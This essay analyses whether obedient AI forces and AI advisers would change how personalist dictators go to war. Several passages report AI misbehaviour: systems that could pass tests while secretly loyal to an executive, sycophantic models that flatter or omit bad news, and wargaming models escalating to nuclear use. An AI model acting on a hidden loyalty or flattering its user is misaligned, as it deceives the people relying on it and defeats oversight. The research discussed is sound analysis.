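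However, a ruler would still have to trust the people who built and maintained his forces. Forethought warns that AI systems might pass every test while being secretly loyal to someone else, such as an executive at the company that made them, and that such loyalties could be very hard to detect. The guardianship dilemma might then apply to engineers instead of generals. A general planning a coup needs other officers and their troops to follow him, which gives the ruler many chances to hear of it, while a few engineers with access to the systems might need almost nobody else. They could be more dangerous to the ruler than a party committee, but they would be a poor substitute for one, because they would have no particular reason to remove him for starting a bad war.

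Forethought's proposed safeguards would deliberately restore the dilemma by making a leader need other people's cooperation again. No single person should be able to direct enough military AI to stage a coup. Junior officers could each command a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a senior commander had to act through them, or using large groups could require approval from several officials, perhaps with a court able to veto unlawful orders. Several independent companies should supply the systems, and people should be able to shut the weapons down remotely. A leader would have reason to abolish these safeguards, and Forethought accepts that a powerful one could remove many of them. It thinks that some would survive because other powerful people benefit from them, and that many leaders would not try to seize power unless they had an easy opportunity.

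### Weeks's eight questions

Weeks's index gives a rough way to judge how far automated forces alone would move a regime towards personal rule. The table paraphrases its eight questions. The answers on the right assume that the leader acquires forces that obey him personally and changes nothing else.

| Question about the leader | Would obedient forces make the answer yes? |
|---|---|
| Does access to high office depend on his personal favour? | No |
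| Do country specialists see the politburo, or its equivalent, as a rubber stamp? | Not at first |
| Does he personally control the security forces? | Yes |
| Does he choose most members of the politburo or its equivalent? | No |
| Is his successor or likely heir from his own family, clan, tribe or minority ethnic group? | No |
| Has he overturned the normal military hierarchy, or created new forces loyal to him personally? | Yes |
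| Has he killed, jailed or exiled dissenting officers, or officers from other regions or groups? | No |
| Has he shut the officer corps out of most decisions? | Probably |

A leader who starts with no yes answers would end up with three out of eight, below Weeks's cutoff of five. The party would still choose senior officials, the members of the ruling committee and the next leader. By this measure, a Soviet general secretary with robot guards would still lead a party regime.

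A regime that already had two yes answers would cross the line. If a leader already picked his own ministers and most of the ruling committee, but the army still answered to its own commanders, obedient forces would take him from two yes answers to five. They would therefore have the most effect on the index where a leader had already begun to escape his party's control. Even five may be too few to matter, because in the 2024 study of nuclear latency the extra aggression was detectable only at scores that require six yes answers.

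Several of the answers are judgement calls. If a leader gave all the orders to the security forces because the law made him commander-in-chief, a researcher would have to decide whether that was personal control. If machines replaced the infantry in an existing division under its existing general, the military hierarchy would look the same on paper. Officers might keep attending meetings and drafting plans long after the leader had stopped needing their agreement. A strict reader could therefore answer no to all three questions that automation affects. Even a generous reader, who answered yes to all three and also counted the politburo as a rubber stamp because its members could no longer enforce a vote, would reach only four yes answers, which is exactly half and one short of the threshold.

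A purge of officers would supply the fifth, but the index could mislead here. Rulers jail officers because officers are dangerous to them. A leader whose forces could not turn on him would have less need to jail anyone, so the answer might stay no throughout his rule even though he was more secure than Saddam. Weeks built her index for rulers who had to free themselves from people with guns, and she identifies those rulers partly by how they treated such people.

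Wright's more recent personalism score has a similar limitation. It also draws on eight features, and obedient forces would directly affect perhaps two of them, the leader's control of the security apparatus and his creation of a paramilitary group. The others include control over appointments, promotion of officers for loyalty, military purges and a party committee that is absent or only approves his decisions. The score is not a simple count of features, so these two do not amount to a quarter of the scale.

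The count also treats the questions as separate, and they may not be. In Weeks's data, a regime usually has nearly all of these features or hardly any. One explanation is that a ruler who controls force can take the rest, by dismissing the committee, filling the ministries and naming his son as heir. If so, three yes answers out of eight would be temporary, because nothing would prevent the leader from taking the party's formal powers when he wanted them.

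But the clustering has other possible explanations. Researchers who already think of a regime as one-man rule may be more likely to answer yes to every question about it. Control of appointments may also come first and lead to control of the army. Stalin used his post as general secretary to place supporters throughout the party in the 1920s, well before his purge of the Red Army in 1937. If so, a party that kept control of appointments might prevent its leader from acquiring forces loyal only to him, because it would choose the people who bought and commanded those forces.

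### Whose orders, and how soon

Obedient AI forces would free a leader from his colleagues outright only if they obeyed him personally. Forces that served the office could make a party committee stronger than it is today. The plotters of 1964 had the support of the head of the KGB, but if the security forces had automatically followed whoever lawfully held the post, the vote alone would have transferred control of them. It would be hard to settle who lawfully held the post if the leader disputed the vote. Forethought considers training systems to predict how an appointed committee would interpret the rules, but warns that the committee could seize power itself if the systems deferred to it completely. Training them to follow the intentions of whoever wrote the rules would give those people too much power. Forces that followed the law would refuse to arrest a party committee illegally, but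 a leader who controlled the legislature or the courts might make the arrests legal first.

Militaries had not come close to this by 2026. According to Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026), the United States struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran and used AI to combine intelligence, help prioritize targets and assemble strike packages. Forethought's 2026 piece adds that Anthropic's AI model Claude reportedly helped with targeting in that war and played some part in the American raid in Venezuela that captured Nicolás Maduro. Staff officers do this kind of work, and orders still passed through people who could question them. The United States had only weak legal barriers to going further. Only a Defense Department directive, which the government could rescind at any time, governed autonomous weapons, and no specific rules covered general-purpose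 AI in the military. Autonomous weapons were one sticking point in a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Foreign Policy expected militaries to adopt AI agents, which act as well as advise, over the next few years for work ranging from logistics and maintenance to offensive cyber operations.

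## Do personalist rulers decide on bad information, and would an AI adviser correct it?

Personalist rulers probably decide on worse information than other leaders, because the people around them depend on them and have good reason to hide bad news. But bad information seems to only partly explain their wars. Saddam Hussein and Vladimir Putin both ignored warnings and kept fighting after the warnings proved right. An honest AI adviser could prevent a war that a ruler would not want if he knew the odds. However, AI models have tended to flatter their users, and a ruler can replace a model whose advice he dislikes.

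### Why advisers hide bad news

Frantz and Ezrow (2011) argue in *The Politics of Dictatorship* that a dictator gets worse advice the more control he has over who advises him. In party and military regimes, senior figures usually work their way up an organisation, which gives them training and some standing of their own. A personalist ruler tends to pick friends and relatives who could not replace him, and he can dismiss them whenever he likes, so they keep quiet about anything he doesn't want to hear. Frantz and Ezrow therefore expected personalist rulers to misread foreign threats more often than other dictators do. They report that their tests consistently linked a dictatorship's institutions to such outcomes, but concede that regimes are hard to classify because their institutions keep shifting.

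Advisers also remember what happened to people who spoke up. In 1982, during the war with Iran, Saddam's health minister reportedly suggested that Saddam step aside for a while to make a ceasefire easier. He was dead soon afterward. The official charge was that he had imported a dangerous medicine, but his colleagues had reason to suspect that he died for his suggestion. An essay that Portside republished points out that people who criticise the boss in a democracy may lose their jobs, while in a dictatorship they may lose their freedom or put their families in danger. The people who take the risk eventually disappear, and Frantz told an interviewer in the Niskanen Center's *Putin's War and Personalist Authoritarianism* that this leaves rulers with nobody to tell them that a plan is bad.

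Radtke, in *War is Bad Advice*, a set of slides on a doctoral dissertation, looked for the effect in data on 2,052 defence ministers. More personalist regimes were more likely to have cronies or frightened people as advisers, and countries with such advisers were more likely to experience conflict. This doesn't show that bad advice caused the conflicts, because fear of a coup may lead a ruler both to put his cousin in charge of the army and to start a conflict abroad.

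Still, bad advice could cause a war. In the earlier example, two countries dispute a prize worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning and loses 10 by fighting. The rival will concede up to 60. If the ruler's advisers persuade him that his chance of winning is 75 percent, he thinks war is worth 65 to him, so he would reject any deal the rival would offer. Even a ruler who would lose office after a defeat might make this mistake, because he doesn't expect to be defeated.

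### Why a rational ruler picks poor advisers

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, use a formal model to show that a ruler can rationally surround himself with people who can't inform him. In the model, the ruler is sometimes vulnerable to his opponents but can't tell when. He can adopt a cautious policy, which requires some sacrifice, or a risky one, which requires none but brings him down if he is vulnerable. Advisers get signals about the danger, and more competent advisers get more accurate ones. But some advisers would do well under the opposition, and they may tell a ruler in danger that he is safe. If the ruler survives, he discovers the lie and the adviser loses his reward.

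Suppose, with invented numbers, that a ruler is vulnerable 20 percent of the time. A perfect expert always knows when, but half of all such experts are secretly disloyal and hide the danger because they can be sure that the ruler will fall. The ruler therefore falls 10 percent of the time. A mediocre adviser is right only 80 percent of the time, and when he sees danger there is an even chance that he is mistaken. Lying is therefore a gamble for him, and suppose that this is enough to keep him honest. The ruler then falls only 4 percent of the time, but he takes precautions 32 percent of the time, half of them needlessly, compared with 10 percent under the expert.

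The ruler's choice of adviser depends on how much he has to lose. If a precaution counts as a loss of 1 and losing power as a loss of 3, his expected loss is 0.40 with the expert and 0.44 with the mediocre adviser, so he hires the expert. If losing power counts as a loss of 5, the expected losses are 0.60 and 0.52, so he hires the mediocre adviser, even though his policy will then be wrong twice as often.

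Egorov and Sonin argue that repression worsens the advice a ruler gets. A ruler who has jailed or killed his opponents can expect worse treatment if he falls, so he cares more about loyalty, and his advice deteriorates. They call the result an "informational bubble". They say their theory is about bad decisions in general, not war specifically. Their examples include Argentina's junta in 1982, and they note that in 2003 the United States, a democracy, badly underestimated the cost of occupying Iraq. Personalist rulers may be more prone to such errors, but other governments make them too.

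### Kuwait, 1990

The invasion of Kuwait is one of the main cases in Weeks's *Dictators at War and Peace*. Recordings and papers that American forces captured in Iraq after 2003 give an unusually close view of how Saddam worked. Few people contradicted him once he had stated an opinion. He planned the invasion with a small group that included relatives and commanders of the Republican Guard, the elite force that carried it out. Nizar al-Khazraji, the army's chief of staff, later said that he learned of it only after it had begun. Saddam didn't ask the professionals who could have explained the military risks, so nobody had to hide those risks from him.

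Saddam Hussein did think about how the United States might react. On 25 July 1990, eight days before he invaded Kuwait, he summoned the American ambassador, April Glaspie. According to the Iraqi transcript, he told her that her society could not accept 10,000 dead in one battle. She told him that Washington took no position on disputes between Arab states, such as his border quarrel with Kuwait.

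A frank general could have told Saddam that his army would lose to an American one, but no one could have known for certain that the Americans would fight, because they hadn't decided. President George H. W. Bush's advisers ended their first meeting after the invasion of Kuwait without agreeing on a response. A better adviser would have given Saddam a range of possible outcomes, some of them disastrous. Whether that would have stopped him depends on how much risk he was willing to take, and he had already gambled on a war with Iran.

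Better information might have prevented the invasion, but Saddam kept his army in Kuwait even when he had much less to guess about. By January 1991 more than half a million American troops had gathered in the region, and the United Nations had authorised force if Iraq did not leave by the 15th. Khazraji says he had warned Saddam in September that Iraq would lose, and Saddam replaced him that autumn. The political scientist Brandon Kinne argues that Saddam stayed because a retreat would have damaged the standing he needed among Arab leaders.

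### Ukraine, 2022

Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022 is harder to reconstruct, because nobody has captured his files. Much of what we know comes from Western and Ukrainian officials, who had reasons to make him look isolated, and from insiders who spoke anonymously.

Accounts of Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine agree that Putin consulted very few people. Mykhaylo Zabrodskyi, Jack Watling and colleagues (2022), writing for the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank, found that Russia planned to overrun Ukraine in about ten days and kept the plan from most of the forces that had to carry it out. The foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, reportedly learned of the invasion only hours before it began. Egorov and Sonin describe how Putin had come to rely on old personal connections, with as many as seven of his former bodyguards rising to high government posts.

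Three days before Russia invaded Ukraine, Russian television showed Putin asking his Security Council whether to recognise two breakaway Ukrainian regions. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, grew so nervous that he endorsed absorbing them into Russia, and Putin had to tell him that this was not the question. An official that frightened was unlikely to volunteer bad news in private. The FSB, the security service that assessed Ukrainian politics and prepared agents in Ukraine, seems to have overstated how readily Ukrainians would accept Russian control. American and British officials said that spring that Putin's advisers were afraid to tell him how badly the war was going. The Strategy Bridge's *Intelligence Failures and Political Misjudgment in an Age of Ideological Change* also blames a system that strongly discouraged people from correcting the leader's mistakes.

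Putin could have heard the case against invading Ukraine. CIA director William Burns went to Moscow in November 2021 to warn of the consequences. In early February 2022 Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired Russian colonel, published an article in Moscow that mocked the idea of a quick victory and predicted that the West would arm Ukraine. Egorov and Sonin write that Putin ignored expert advice, public and private, unless it fully supported the war.

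Fear can't explain the whole mistake either. American officials, who had no reason to fear Putin, also thought Kyiv might fall within days. They were right that an invasion would bring sanctions and Western hostility, but an adviser in Moscow who didn't fear Putin might well have been as wrong about the fighting as those who did.

Putin learned the truth within weeks, when his forces had to withdraw from around Kyiv. In September he called up about 300,000 reservists to continue the war. Perhaps he would not have invaded if he had foreseen this. But once the facts were plain, he chose a long war over admitting failure, much as Saddam had chosen to stay in Kuwait.

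### What an honest machine could change

An AI adviser has no career to protect and no family for a ruler to threaten. It can correct him in private, whereas a general who contradicts him at a meeting embarrasses him in front of others. It can also read fuel records and maintenance logs directly, before several layers of officials make them look better.

An AI adviser could also free him from the choice between loyalty and competence. If the ruler in the example above had an adviser that was always right and never disloyal, he would take precautions only in the fifth of cases that call for them, and he would never lose power. Egorov and Sonin observe that a ruler who relies on subordinates for private information in effect shares power with them. With a good enough AI, he could be well informed without sharing power. His decisions would improve, and he would lose one of his few reasons to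 listen to his ministers.

Whether better information would lead to fewer wars depends on what the ruler wants. In the earlier example, a leader makes one final demand, knowing only that a war would cost his rival between 0 and 20. Suppose an AI adviser narrows this range to between 8 and 12.

| Leader | Chance of war when the rival's cost is 0 to 20 | Chance of war when it is 8 to 12 |
|---|---|---|
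| Bears the full cost of 10 | 25% | 0% |
| Bears a cost of 2 | 45% | 0% |
| Bears a cost of 2 and gains 15 from war | 82.5% | 100% |

The two leaders who gain nothing from fighting now demand 58, which the rival is sure to accept, so the careless leader becomes as peaceful as the careful one. But the leader who gains from war values it at 63, and he now knows that the rival will concede 62 at most. When he didn't know the rival's limit, he had a reason to try for a deal, but the adviser's information removes that reason.

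### Models that flatter

AI models can be sycophantic, telling people what they want to hear. One cause is that companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because the update had made the model far too flattering. The company said that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

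Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested 11 leading models on questions about personal conduct. The models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did, even when the users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Participants in their experiments rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the flattering model more. Even a ruler who wanted the best adviser might therefore choose the one that agreed with him.

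In an experiment at Princeton, 557 people tried to work out a hidden rule behind sequences of numbers with an AI system's help. An ordinary chatbot did about as badly as one instructed to flatter, and people using either became more confident without getting closer to the answer. People discovered the rule about five times as often when the examples they saw came from the true rule, whatever they had guessed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew attention to the experiment in *Sycophantic AI distorts belief, manufacturing certainty where there should be doubt* and wondered what it implied for decisions about war.

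Knowing about the problem might not protect a ruler from it. According to Arkeus' *Delusional Spiraling*, Chandra and colleagues at MIT ran 10,000 simulations in which an ideally rational person talked to a chatbot that sometimes flattered them. Even when it did so only 10 percent of the time, the person was significantly more likely to end up convinced of something false. The people were simulated, so the result doesn't show how often real models flatter anyone.

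An AI adviser can flatter a ruler without lying to him, by leaving out bad news. Suppose the adviser receives ten reports, four suggesting that an attack will succeed and six that it will fail, and each should shift the odds of success by a factor of 1.5, up or down. A ruler who starts at even odds and reads all ten should put his chance of success at about 31 percent. If the AI shows him only the four favorable reports, all of them accurate, and he takes them for a fair sample, he will put it at about 84 percent.

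All these results come from models of 2025 and early 2026, tested on everyday questions, puzzles or simulations. Newer models may flatter less, and a defence ministry could train one specifically to forecast, scoring its predictions against what happened. We should not assume either that AI advisers will flatter a ruler as his ministers do or that they will be frank because they have nothing to lose.

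### Who picks the model and who feeds it

A ruler can replace an AI model more quickly and privately than he can replace a general. He can also reword his question, tell the model to assume that the enemy is weak, or ask several models and keep the answer he likes. If each of five models independently has a 70 percent chance of warning him against a war, there is an 83 percent chance that at least one won't. An AI adviser can't be frightened into silence, but a ruler who shops around in this way will get much the same advice as one whose advisers are afraid of him.

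An AI adviser would still get much of its information from the ruler's officials. Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that AI could reinforce an autocratic regime's own illusions. They dispute the common view that AI will simply strengthen dictators by telling them what their subjects think without the risks of elections or open debate. AI systems make biased judgements in democracies too, but the people they harm there can protest, which exposes the errors. In an autocracy, much of the bias may stay invisible, above all to the people at the top.

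During China's Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign that began in 1958, local officials reported enormous harvests that did not exist. The state took grain based on those reports, and tens of millions of people died in the famine. An AI adviser with only the officials' figures would have calculated that China had plenty of food.

How much an AI adviser could help depends on whether it has evidence besides officials' reports. Suppose half of an army's brigades are fit to fight and their commanders all report that they are ready, but so do four in five commanders of the unfit brigades. Then 90 percent of brigades will be reported ready, but only 56 percent of those will be fit. An AI system that knew how often commanders lied could correct the total, but it couldn't tell which of the brigades reported ready were fit. For that it would need satellite images, repair records or intercepted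 calls. Officials who knew what it was checking would start to falsify that evidence too, although satellite images are much harder to fake than reports.

Farrell and colleagues wrote before chatbots became widespread. Rulers can now use models that foreign companies have trained largely on text from freer countries, so a dictator's AI adviser need not reflect his country's censorship. But such a model still depends on his officials for information about the state of his own army, which was among the things Saddam and Putin misjudged.

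### Models that played the leader

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) offers the most detailed recent evidence of how AI models reason in a crisis. Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, ran 21 games, with 329 turns in all, in which models played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The options ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

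Tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for military targets, appeared in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike on the other's homeland. All-out nuclear war happened three times, and in two of those cases an accident had pushed GPT-5.2 beyond the extreme action it had chosen. Eight of the options were concessions, from a minimal one to surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when losing.

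Deadlines seemed to affect GPT-5.2's play a great deal. In games with no time limit, it crossed the threshold of tactical nuclear use 17 percent of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with a deadline, it crossed that threshold every time and won 75 percent. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

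The models' forecasts tell us more than their strikes do about how they would perform as a ruler's advisers. They usually predicted their opponents fairly well, but failed at some of the most important moments. In one game, Claude was close to victory with a turn to spare and interpreted GPT-5.2's unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. In another, Gemini noted that its opponent's bluffs might conceal a real attack, but still forecast restraint and suffered a nuclear strike. Neither model had a reason to flatter anyone. Both treated a record of bluffing as a guide to the future, as some of Saddam's and Putin's neighbours did.

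The models' violence in the simulation is weaker evidence about how they would advise a leader. Each model was assigned a country, a leader with a personality and a contest to win, and in some scenarios the instructions included a warning that the opportunity might not come again. No real lives were at stake. An adviser tells a person what might happen, and that person weighs the answer and can reject it. A model that plays a ruthless leader well might also be good at explaining why ruthlessness would end in disaster. Payne notes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions.

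The sensitivity to framing probably carries over, because a ruler writes the question. If he tells his adviser that this is his last chance to act, he may get more aggressive advice than if he asks about the same dispute without a deadline. Payne cites earlier research by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) in which models facing a crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than human experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was presented. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends such testing to arms control, where a concession can be the right answer. The most relevant test here would have models advise a leader who has already decided to fight, but no such experiment seems to have been published.

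### Trusting the machine too much

A leader could also believe an AI adviser too readily. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect existing AI systems to influence decisions to go to war in two ways. Automated defences might start a conflict on their own, for example when underwater drones from two navies collide or a computer retaliates for a cyberattack. Systems that predict threats and recommend responses might also shape what human leaders decide.

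Erskine and Miller worry most about leaders who mistake a model's fluency for judgement. They argue that language models predict likely text, whether or not it is true, so a false statement is not a malfunction. People already tend to defer to computers, and they may defer more to one that seems to reason. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* adds that heavy reliance on AI in a crisis could cause unintended clashes and leave less time for diplomacy.

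A model can be worth consulting without seeking the truth, just as a barometer is, so the argument about truth goes too far. The model's forecasts need to come true often enough, and its makers can test that on past crises and on new ones as they unfold. War forecasts are hard to test this way because wars are rare and no two crises are alike.

An elected leader with frank experts loses something if he trusts an AI model over them, but a personalist ruler whose experts stay silent might gain from trusting one, provided that the model was honest and he didn't choose it for its agreeable answers. However, Erskine and Miller point out that leaders might use AI to disown responsibility for going to war. If a party committee or an electorate wanted to punish a leader for a disastrous war, he might say that the AI had recommended it.

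### Obeying without flattering

An adviser can work wholeheartedly for a government and still tell it the truth. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto warned Japan's prime minister in 1940 that he could run wild for six months or a year against the United States and Britain, but had no confidence in a second or third year of war. His warning proved correct, but it did not stop the government from going to war. As war approached, he devised the attack on Pearl Harbor and pressed it on a reluctant naval staff, because he thought Japan's best chance lay in crippling the American fleet at the start.

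An obedient AI system could also flatter a leader. But a system that is aligned in Christiano's sense, meaning that it tries to do what the leader wants, should warn him of a likely defeat if he wants to win. A flattering system fails by that standard because it pleases him at the expense of his aims. Engineers who made AI more faithful to its user's considered goals might therefore also make it less sycophantic.

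However, leaders don't always want accurate information. A ruler who wants to win may also want to hear that he is winning, and he can order his AI to leave out reports he considers defeatist. If the AI obeyed, it would give him a flattering picture of the war, and it could keep reporting bad news only by disobeying that order.

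## Would AI forces let unchecked rulers win the wars they now lose?

AI forces would probably let unchecked rulers win some of the wars they now lose. Personalist rulers lose a larger share of their wars than other leaders do, partly because they keep their armies weak for fear of coups, and a ruler with obedient forces would have no reason to do that. But he might still pick fights that no army of his could win, and his forces would need better information than such regimes usually collect. Stronger forces might not lead to more wars, because his neighbours could give way without fighting.

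### How often personalist rulers lose

Personalist rulers lost 56 to 73 percent of the wars they started between 1921 and 2007, according to figures that Koning's *Why Putin is Losing* (2022) takes from a chapter of Weeks's 2014 book. By the same figures, democracies and autocracies with strong elites lost 26 to 28 percent. Those autocracies are probably party regimes and not juntas, which lost three of the eight wars they fought. Reiter and Stam's *Democracies at War* (2002) found that democracies win about 80 percent of their wars.

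The junta figure depends heavily on how a few wars are classified. In the roundtable by Reiter and colleagues, Weisiger notes that Japan fought four of the eight wars, and that Weeks counts the Pacific War as a defeat but the war with China and two border wars with the Soviet Union as draws. If the China war and the second border war were counted as defeats, juntas would have lost five wars out of eight. If all four were counted as one long unsuccessful war, juntas would have lost three out of five. Either way, their record would look like that of personalist rulers.

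Personalist rulers have started few wars. Mukhametov counts seven to ten between 1946 and 2007, depending on how he classifies the regimes. If they had started ten and lost six, luck would be an unlikely explanation for the gap between them and democracies, because with a democracy's risk of defeat, about 27 percent, they would lose six or more out of ten only about 3 percent of the time. But a single ruler, such as Saddam, can account for several of the ten wars, and scholars have to decide whether a war like his with Iran was a draw or a defeat.

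A ruler can lose because his army fights badly or because he starts wars he is unlikely to win. Stam argues in *Why democracies win more wars than autocracies* that dictators tend to start risky wars. Saddam's army had many faults in 1991, but no reform would have enabled Iraq to beat the United States and its allies. A ruler willing to attack with a 40 percent chance of winning will lose often even with an excellent army, because he will be tempted to use it against stronger opponents.

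### Armies built not to rebel

Political scientists use the term "coup-proofing" for the steps a ruler takes to keep his own forces from overthrowing him. According to Downes in the roundtable, the main ones are replacing able officers with loyal ones, setting up several forces that don't answer to one another, stopping neighbouring units from communicating, and allowing little realistic training. These steps make a coup harder to organise, but fighting a battle also requires officers to trust each other, share information and move their troops together at short notice.

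Caitlin Talmadge's book *The Dictator's Army* (2015) compares how armies promote officers, train, arrange command and share information. One comparison is between North and South Vietnam, which were part of the same country until 1954. The North's party leaders had little reason to fear a coup and could let their army train hard and promote good commanders. South Vietnam's president, Ngo Dinh Diem, survived a coup attempt in 1960 and relied heavily on officers he trusted personally.

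At the battle of Ap Bac in January 1963, a South Vietnamese force with helicopters and armoured vehicles attacked a few hundred Viet Cong, outnumbering them by about four to one. The corps commander, a Diem loyalist, had his paratroopers dropped on the wrong side of the battlefield, and the Viet Cong escaped in the night. Ten months later, Diem's generals overthrew him, and he was killed.

The two armies may also have differed in how much their soldiers believed in the cause. But Talmadge points to units in the South's army, above all its First Division, that fought well under able commanders and with serious training, even though they served the same government as the soldiers who failed elsewhere.

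Her study of Iraq comes closer to isolating the effect of coup-proofing, because the ruler stayed the same. In the first years of the war with Iran, Saddam kept tight personal control over his commanders, and the army performed poorly. After Iran captured the Faw peninsula in February 1986, he expanded the Republican Guard, let its units train together for large operations, and gave some commanders more freedom. In April 1988 Iraq retook Faw in less than two days. By then Iraq was also using chemical weapons on a large scale and Iran was exhausted, so the new methods don't fully explain the victory.

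### Loyal or able

A sensible ruler may accept a worse army for the same reason he accepts worse advisers. In an earlier model of dictators and their viziers, Egorov and Sonin treat an able subordinate as more dangerous than a mediocre one because he can tell when betrayal would benefit him. One of them described the model in The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013) as a "toy model", useful for a rough idea of how things work but often no good for precise estimates. Scott Gehlbach and two co-authors have been extending the idea to a deputy who can try to replace the ruler in a coup, which is closer to a general's position.

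The table uses invented numbers to apply the idea to a ruler choosing a commander. The harm to the ruler is 5 from a coup, 1 from a lost war he can expect to survive, and 2 from a lost war that would endanger his rule.

| Commander | Chance of defeat | Chance of a coup | Ruler's expected loss if defeat costs 1 | Ruler's expected loss if defeat costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able general | 30% | 10% | 0.8 | 1.1 |
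| Loyal mediocrity | 60% | 2% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Equally able, obedient AI | 30% | 0% | 0.3 | 0.6 |

When the ruler's penalty for defeat is only 1, he picks the mediocre general and doubles his chance of losing the war. When the penalty is 2, he picks the able general, much as Saddam loosened his control of the army once the war threatened his rule. A ruler who faces little punishment for defeat is therefore more willing both to go to war and to do so with a bad army.

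Repression also gives the ruler more reason to choose a loyal general over an able one, because a ruler who has jailed his opponents can expect harsher treatment if he is overthrown. Suppose this raises his loss from a coup from 5 to 10. Even if his loss from defeat is 2, his expected loss is now 1.4 with the mediocre general and 1.6 with the able one, so he goes back to the mediocre one.

With obedient AI, a dictator would not have to choose between an able general and a loyal one. He could give the best available system command of all his forces, let his units share information, and rehearse large operations near the capital. In the table, this cuts his chance of defeat from 60 percent to 30 percent when the penalty for defeat is 1. When the penalty is 2, he would have hired the able general anyway, so the AI makes him safer at home but no better at fighting. The rulers who have weakened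 their armies most should therefore gain the most military strength from obedient AI.

A ruler might get part of this gain without robots. If AI surveillance could reliably detect plots in time to stop them, he could let human officers train together and talk to one another. But officers who knew that software was reading every message might hesitate to report problems or take the initiative, and a good army needs them to do both.

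Obedient AI frees a ruler from choosing between loyalty and ability only if he believes that it is obedient. If he feared that the engineers had built in a loyalty to someone else, he might buy from several suppliers, keep their systems apart and refuse to give any of them a full picture of the battlefield. He would then be coup-proofing again, which would weaken his forces in battle in some of the same ways.

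### What military AI depends on

Loyalty alone would not make AI forces effective in war. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, a 2023 article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that AI succeeds in business because of conditions that war tends to destroy. It divides a decision into data, prediction, judgement and action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, but someone still has to supply good data and decide which outcomes matter. For example, a forecast can give the chance of rain, but whether to carry an umbrella depends on how much a person minds getting wet.

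Companies have done best with AI on tasks that have clear goals and plenty of past examples. Wars are rare and differ from one another, and an enemy has good reason to behave in ways the system has never seen or to corrupt its data. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on an American missile defence system because he thought nobody could write reliable software for it. Its designers couldn't know what the enemy's missiles and decoys would look like, or test the system under realistic conditions. Programmers had made other military software reliable by repairing it in the field, but a battle lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that.

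According to the article, automation should work best where armed forces already follow standard procedures, as in logistics, personnel and intelligence analysis. The article describes this limit as a problem for every military, but a coup-proofed army seems an especially bad place for such systems. Units that are forbidden to talk to each other do not build up a shared picture of the battlefield. In Egypt before the 1967 war, Nasser's military rival controlled the intelligence agencies, which were so busy spying on Nasser and his allies that they collected little about Israel's army. An AI system that relied on those agencies would have had little information about the enemy.

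Dictators may also buy the wrong things. Koning suggests that they prefer weapons they can show off, such as Russia's hypersonic missiles, to necessities such as logistics. In the first weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, Russian vehicles waited for fuel and repairs in columns up to 60 kilometres long. A ruler with the same preference would buy impressive drones and neglect the maintenance records needed to keep them flying.

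One-man rule does have an advantage here, because an AI system needs clear goals and a dictator can set them without reconciling ministries, allies and voters. According to the article, AI is likely to suit authoritarian governments well for censorship, surveillance and repression, where they have strong institutions and agree on what they want. Such a ruler might be secure at home long before his AI forces were much use abroad. He would then have the freedom from punishment that Weeks associates with aggression, but his army would be no better than Saddam's.

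The article's scepticism has held up only in part. Its joke was that war "at machine speed" would always be ten years away, but by 2026 the United States was using AI to help choose and prioritise targets across its war on Iran. That campaign fits the article's main argument fairly well, because the American military has spent decades building the networks, databases and procedures that such systems rely on. It shows much less about what the same software would do for a regime without them.

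AI as capable as the systems Forethought has in mind could do some of the missing institutional work itself, such as cleaning up records, writing procedures and repairing software during a battle. It could not recover facts that nobody had recorded, though it might gather new ones with its own sensors. Some of the bad data also comes from coup-proofing, so a ruler who no longer feared his army could let his units talk to each other. The objection is therefore strongest for a period in which machines could replace many soldiers but still depended on human staff to supply and correct them.

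### Would stronger armies mean more wars?

Suppose the systems did work and raised a ruler's chance of beating his neighbour from 50 percent to 80. He would not necessarily attack more often, because the neighbour could see the change too and would concede more to avoid a war.

In the earlier bargaining example, the prize was worth 100, war cost each side 10, and the odds were even, so both countries preferred any deal that gave the ruler's side between 40 and 60 to fighting. If the ruler's side has an 80 percent chance of winning, the range moves to between 70 and 90, but it is still 20 points wide.

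The same is true when the ruler has to guess how much the neighbour would concede. With the neighbour's cost of war anywhere from 0 to 20, a ruler who bears a cost of 10 demanded 55 at even odds and faced a 25 percent chance of war. At 80 percent odds he demands 85, and the chance of war is still 25 percent. The odds of victory don't affect the chance of war as long as both sides know them. But the neighbour now keeps 15 points in a settlement instead of 45, a loss that a count of wars would miss. If the neighbour refuses, the ruler is also more likely to win the war that follows.

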